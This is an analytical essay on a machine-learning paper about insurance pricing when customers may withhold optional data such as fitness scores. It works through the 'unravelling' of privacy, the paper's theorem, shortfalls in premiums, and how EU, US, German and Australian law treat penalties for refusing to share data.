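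At first nobody shares and everyone pays $30,000. The two customers who cost the least can save money by sharing, so they do. The other three cost $40,000 on average, so the insurer raises their price to that amount. The customer who costs $30,000 then shares too, which raises the price for the remaining two to $45,000. The next customer shares, and the last one pays $50,000. The insurer now knows what all five cost, including the one who never shared.

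The law professor Scott Peppet applied this argument to privacy in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011). Peppet argues that giving people control over their data does little to protect them if refusing to share it reveals what they want to hide.

Unravelling can stop early if people value their privacy. Suppose each of the five customers would pay up to $12,000 to keep their score private. The two cheapest still share, and the price for those who stay silent rises to $40,000. The customer who costs $30,000 could save $10,000 by sharing, but that is less than the $12,000 they would pay for privacy, so they stay silent and pay $10,000 more than they cost.

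PUC stops the process by fixing the price for customers who don't share their data. The base model averages over all customers, including those who share, so that price stays at $30,000 whoever shares. The two lowest-cost customers share their data, and the others have no reason to do so.

### Theorem 2 and the bonus scheme

In their second theorem, Leemann and colleagues assume that customers see their quotes with and without the optional data, and share it only if doing so doesn't raise the price. They also assume that the insurer must quote non-sharers the base model's prediction. Under these conditions, the PUC model has the lowest possible loss.

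The proof takes one fitness score z at a time. If the insurer quotes more than the base price for that score, customers withhold it and pay the base price, so only a lower quote can make a difference. Suppose some lower quote would reduce the expected loss. Because the loss is convex (it curves upwards on both sides of its minimum), the best estimate E[Y | b, z] must also lie below the base price. The insurer can then quote that estimate, and customers will share their score to get it. If no lower quote would help, the insurer can do no better than the base price, which these customers pay when they withhold their score.

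The theorem assumes the fixed base price but does not show that an insurer would choose it. An insurer free to set any price could predict more accurately by charging non-sharers their average cost, and unravelling would begin. The authors justify the assumption by citing laws that, they say, stop insurers in many countries from raising the base premium for non-sharers.

An insurer could also make the choice for its customers by ignoring any score that would raise their premium. Sharing could then only lower the premium, and the paper shows that PUC with this rule has the lowest loss of any model in which sharing never raises it. In the five-customer example, the customers who cost $40,000 and $50,000 could share their scores and still pay $30,000.

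Elsewhere in their appendix, Leemann and colleagues argue against models in which people can only do worse by sharing less. They write that such a model would have to treat everyone who refuses as if they had the worst possible score. But the bonus scheme is such a model, and refusers pay only the base price under it. This is possible because sharers with bad scores don't get accurate quotes. The appendix's argument holds only if sharers must get accurate quotes whatever their score.

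### Premiums that do not cover the costs

The paper measures the insurer's interest by prediction error and does not add up the premiums. PUC's quotes for the three customers in New South Wales are $3,000, $5,000 and $24,000, which total $32,000, but the customers' treatment costs $72,000. With either the base model or the full model, the quotes total exactly $72,000.

PUC's total squared error is a third lower than the base model's, but PUC leaves the insurer $40,000 short. The base model overcharges the two sharers by as much in total as it undercharges the non-sharer, so its errors cancel out. PUC removes only the overcharges, so nothing offsets the undercharge.

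In general, the expected shortfall per customer with base features b is

shortfall = P(A = 0 | b) · (E[Y | b, A = 0] − E[Y | b])

In the example this is one third of $40,000, or about $13,333 for each of the three. The difference in brackets is the penalty for refusing under the full model, so the insurer loses exactly the revenue the penalty would have brought in. If non-sharers cost less than average to insure, the insurer has a surplus instead. For a fixed difference in cost between sharers and non-sharers, the shortfall is largest when half the customers share.

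The table shows some ways to recover the missing $40,000.

| Pricing | Sharers pay | Non-sharer pays | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUC | $3,000 and $5,000 | $24,000 | $32,000 |
| PUC plus the same amount for everyone | $16,333 and $18,333 | $37,333 | $72,000 |
| PUC plus the same percentage for everyone | $6,750 and $11,250 | $54,000 | $72,000 |
| PUC with the sharers covering the gap equally | $23,000 and $25,000 | $24,000 | $72,000 |

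Any uniform increase raises the non-sharer's quote above the base price of $24,000, which brings back part of the penalty. If the sharers cover the gap instead, their quotes match those under the most accurate version of conditional statistical parity, the fairness criterion that the authors rejected because it makes sharers' quotes inaccurate.

If non-sharers pay E[Y | b], and premiums from everyone with features b must average E[Y | b] to cover the costs, then the sharers' premiums must average E[Y | b] too. Strategic customers make the problem worse, because they share only if their quote is no higher than E[Y | b]. No sharer's quote can then exceed the required average, so every quote must equal E[Y | b]. The insurer can therefore fund bonuses only with money from outside this group of customers.

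### Where the money could come from

A government could subsidise the scheme, or the insurer could pay for bonuses out of its profit margin or advertising budget. The insurer could also charge customers with other base features more, but then those who don't share their data would pay more than their own base price. Competition limits every option except the subsidy, because a rival without such a scheme has no shortfall to cover.

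An insurer that gave the two sharers only a tenth of the PUC discount would quote them $21,900 and $22,100 and lose $4,000 instead of $40,000. But these quotes would no longer be the best estimates that sharers are meant to get under PUC, and fewer people would share their data.

A third possibility is that the app makes people healthier. The paper's model leaves this out because it treats fitness as something customers already have and choose whether to reveal. If the app did reduce costs, the base price from before its launch would have been higher, and non-sharers would still be paying it. But if sharers pay only what they now cost, the higher base price closes the gap completely only if sharers used to cost as much as non-sharers. That would mean the app caused the entire difference between the two groups, and none of it came from fitter people being more willing to sign up.

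Leemann and colleagues leave PUC's long-term effects, and how it encourages people to improve, to future work. They also note that the users they model act either entirely strategically or entirely on privacy grounds, and suggest modelling people who would pay somewhat more for privacy. Such people would reduce the insurer's shortfall. With PUC's fixed price of $30,000, the shortfall would be $30,000 if the five customers cared only about money. If each valued privacy at $12,000, the customer who costs $20,000 would stay silent and pay $30,000, and the shortfall would fall to $20,000.

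### Consent in European law

For Theorem 2 to apply, the law would have to ensure that people who refuse to share optional data pay the base price. European data protection law gives this some support, but only indirectly.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent in Article 4(11) as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. Under Article 7(4), making a contract conditional on consent to data processing that the contract does not need counts heavily against the consent being free. According to Recital 42, in the preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment.

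The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained these provisions in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It counts extra costs and significant negative consequences as detriment and expects the company to prove that people had a free choice, but it accepts that the GDPR does not rule out every incentive.

On this reading, raising the third customer's quote from $24,000 to $64,000 for declining an app looks like detriment. If people could not refuse freely, the consent of those who agreed is invalid, so an insurer relying on that consent is not allowed to process the sharers' scores. PUC would require the insurer to quote the non-sharer E[Y | b], but the GDPR does not entitle the non-sharer to that quote.

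A bonus is harder to judge. Under PUC, the third customer would pay about $20,000 more than either sharer with the same base features. The insurer would have to show that people still had a free choice with that much money at stake, and the GDPR sets no figure for how large an incentive may be.

The rules on consent also don't settle whether an insurer may use the fact that data is missing. Consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data, and an insurer might claim a legitimate interest in knowing who uses its app. That claim would be weaker if the insurer used the missing data to estimate someone's fitness, because the GDPR protects health data more strictly.

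### Data minimisation

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose of the processing. Leemann and colleagues contrast their approach, in which users judge relevance, with earlier work in which the decision maker chooses which features to collect for each person. They add that an organisation should not collect optional data that cannot affect the decision.

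But the user's choice does not replace the legal duty. Even if a customer is happy to share data that the insurer doesn't need, the insurer must not collect them. In a borderline case from the paper's experiments, on the Adult income data with strategic withholding, knowing people's education reduced PUCIDA's error rate to 15.94%, from 16.05% for the base model. An organisation would struggle to argue that it needed everyone's educational record for a gain of 0.11 percentage points.

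The automatic bonus scheme raises a similar question, because an insurer that ignores bad scores must still receive them to know that they are bad, and so collects health data that it will not use. Running the comparison on the customer's phone and sending only the favourable scores would avoid this.

### Price differences in American law

California's privacy law comes closer to regulating the price of refusing. Section 1798.125 of the state's Civil Code forbids businesses to discriminate against consumers for exercising their privacy rights, for instance by charging them more. These rights include having data deleted and stopping their sale, and it is not clear that they cover declining an app in the first place. The section also permits price differences that are reasonably related to the value of the consumer's data to the business. Businesses may pay people for their data too, if they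 opt in and the incentive is not unjust, unreasonable, coercive or usurious. So a business may charge people more for keeping their data private if it can justify the amount. (The law exempts much of the medical information that federal health privacy rules cover, so it would often not apply to a health insurer's own records.)

Leemann and colleagues write that US health insurance premiums may depend on only five factors: location, age, tobacco use, plan category and whether the plan covers dependents. The Affordable Care Act sets this limit for individual and small-employer plans. Insurers therefore cannot charge people more for refusing to share fitness data, but they also cannot price by fitness score, so they could not offer PUC's quotes to people who share.

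Australia, where the paper sets its example, has a similar rule. Apart from some adjustments for age, private health insurers must charge everyone in a state the same premium for the same product, regardless of their health. Fitness schemes there have to offer rewards instead of individual premiums. PUC is more useful where the law allows individual pricing based on personal data, as it often does for life or car insurance.

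American law makes an exception for wellness programmes in employers' health plans. A plan may give employees who meet health targets a reward worth up to 30% of the cost of their own coverage, or up to 50% for anti-smoking programmes. It must offer an alternative to people who cannot reasonably meet the target. If coverage costs $24,000, the 30% limit is $7,200, far less than the $21,000 and $19,000 that PUC would take off the sharers' premiums.

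The federal rules count avoiding a surcharge as a reward, just like receiving a discount. An employer's plan may therefore add a surcharge to the premiums of employees who stay out of the programme, within the same limit. Theorem 2 assumes the law forbids this kind of increase.

### A German tariff that penalised refusal

A German court case involved an insurer that openly charged for refusal, without machine learning. The insurer, part of the Generali group, sold disability insurance linked to the group's Vitality fitness programme. Customers earned points for exercise and medical check-ups, and the points determined their status. According to the appeal judgment, OLG München's *Unwirksamkeit von Überschuss- und Übermittlungsklausel in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2022), the lowest status, Bronze, could raise the premium by 2% compared with the previous year, while the highest, Platinum,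 could lower it by 1.25%.

Under one clause, the insurer treated customers as if they had not behaved in a health-conscious way if it did not receive their status in time, for example because they had left the programme or objected to the transfer of their data. This resembles the worst-score rule that Leemann and colleagues warn against.

The Munich court struck the clause down on a narrower ground than consent. As worded, the clause made customers bear the risk even when the insurer was at fault for the data not arriving. The insurer replied that it had only meant cases for which the customer was responsible, but the court found that the wording did not make this clear. An insurer could try again with a clause limited to deliberate refusals, and the court's reasoning does not settle whether that would be fair.

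OLG München rejected a second clause because it did not explain how a customer's status would affect the premium. The insurer paid for the discounts only out of its surplus, the money left over when claims are lower than expected. Customers could not tell from the clause that they might get no discount in a year without a surplus, or that their discount could depend on how other members behaved. The court objected that customers could supply their data and get nothing in return.

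The Federal Court of Justice ruled on 12 June 2024 that two clauses of the tariff were invalid because they were unclear and put customers at an unreasonable disadvantage, as the German medical site Journalmed reported in *Streit um Fitness-Tarif*. The ruling did not invalidate tariffs based on tracking data as such, according to *Telematiktarife in der Berufsunfähigkeitsversicherung* (2024), Universität Münster's announcement of a lecture on the case.

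German private health insurance has a stricter limit. Rudkowski (2023) explains in *Tarifdifferenzierung in der privaten Krankenversicherung* that insurers may generally base premiums on a customer's health behaviour at the time of signing, but later changes in the risk do not affect the premium. An insurer could therefore ask for a fitness score with the application, but could not adjust the premium as the score changed.

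### Pending changes and a proposed right

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend both the GDPR and the AI Act to reduce costs for businesses (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on the data protection part on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The GDPR's existing rules on consent apply until Parliament and the member states adopt a final text.

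The AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Their providers have duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them. None of them specifies how a model should treat a refusal to share data.

In a June 2023 version of their paper, Leemann and colleagues suggested that inferring private facts from a refusal to share data might be illegal disparate treatment. In American discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, and refusing to share data is not one. The final version describes the inference as unethical instead.

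Wachter and Mittelstadt's "right to reasonable inferences" is also not existing law. They proposed it because they found that European data protection law gave people little control over what companies infer about them. For high-risk inferences, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether its methods are reliable. People could then challenge the result. An insurer might pass the reliability test, since non-sharers in the example do cost more, but it would still have to justify using a refusal as evidence. Under AIR, it could not make that case, because AIR forbids the inference even when it is accurate.
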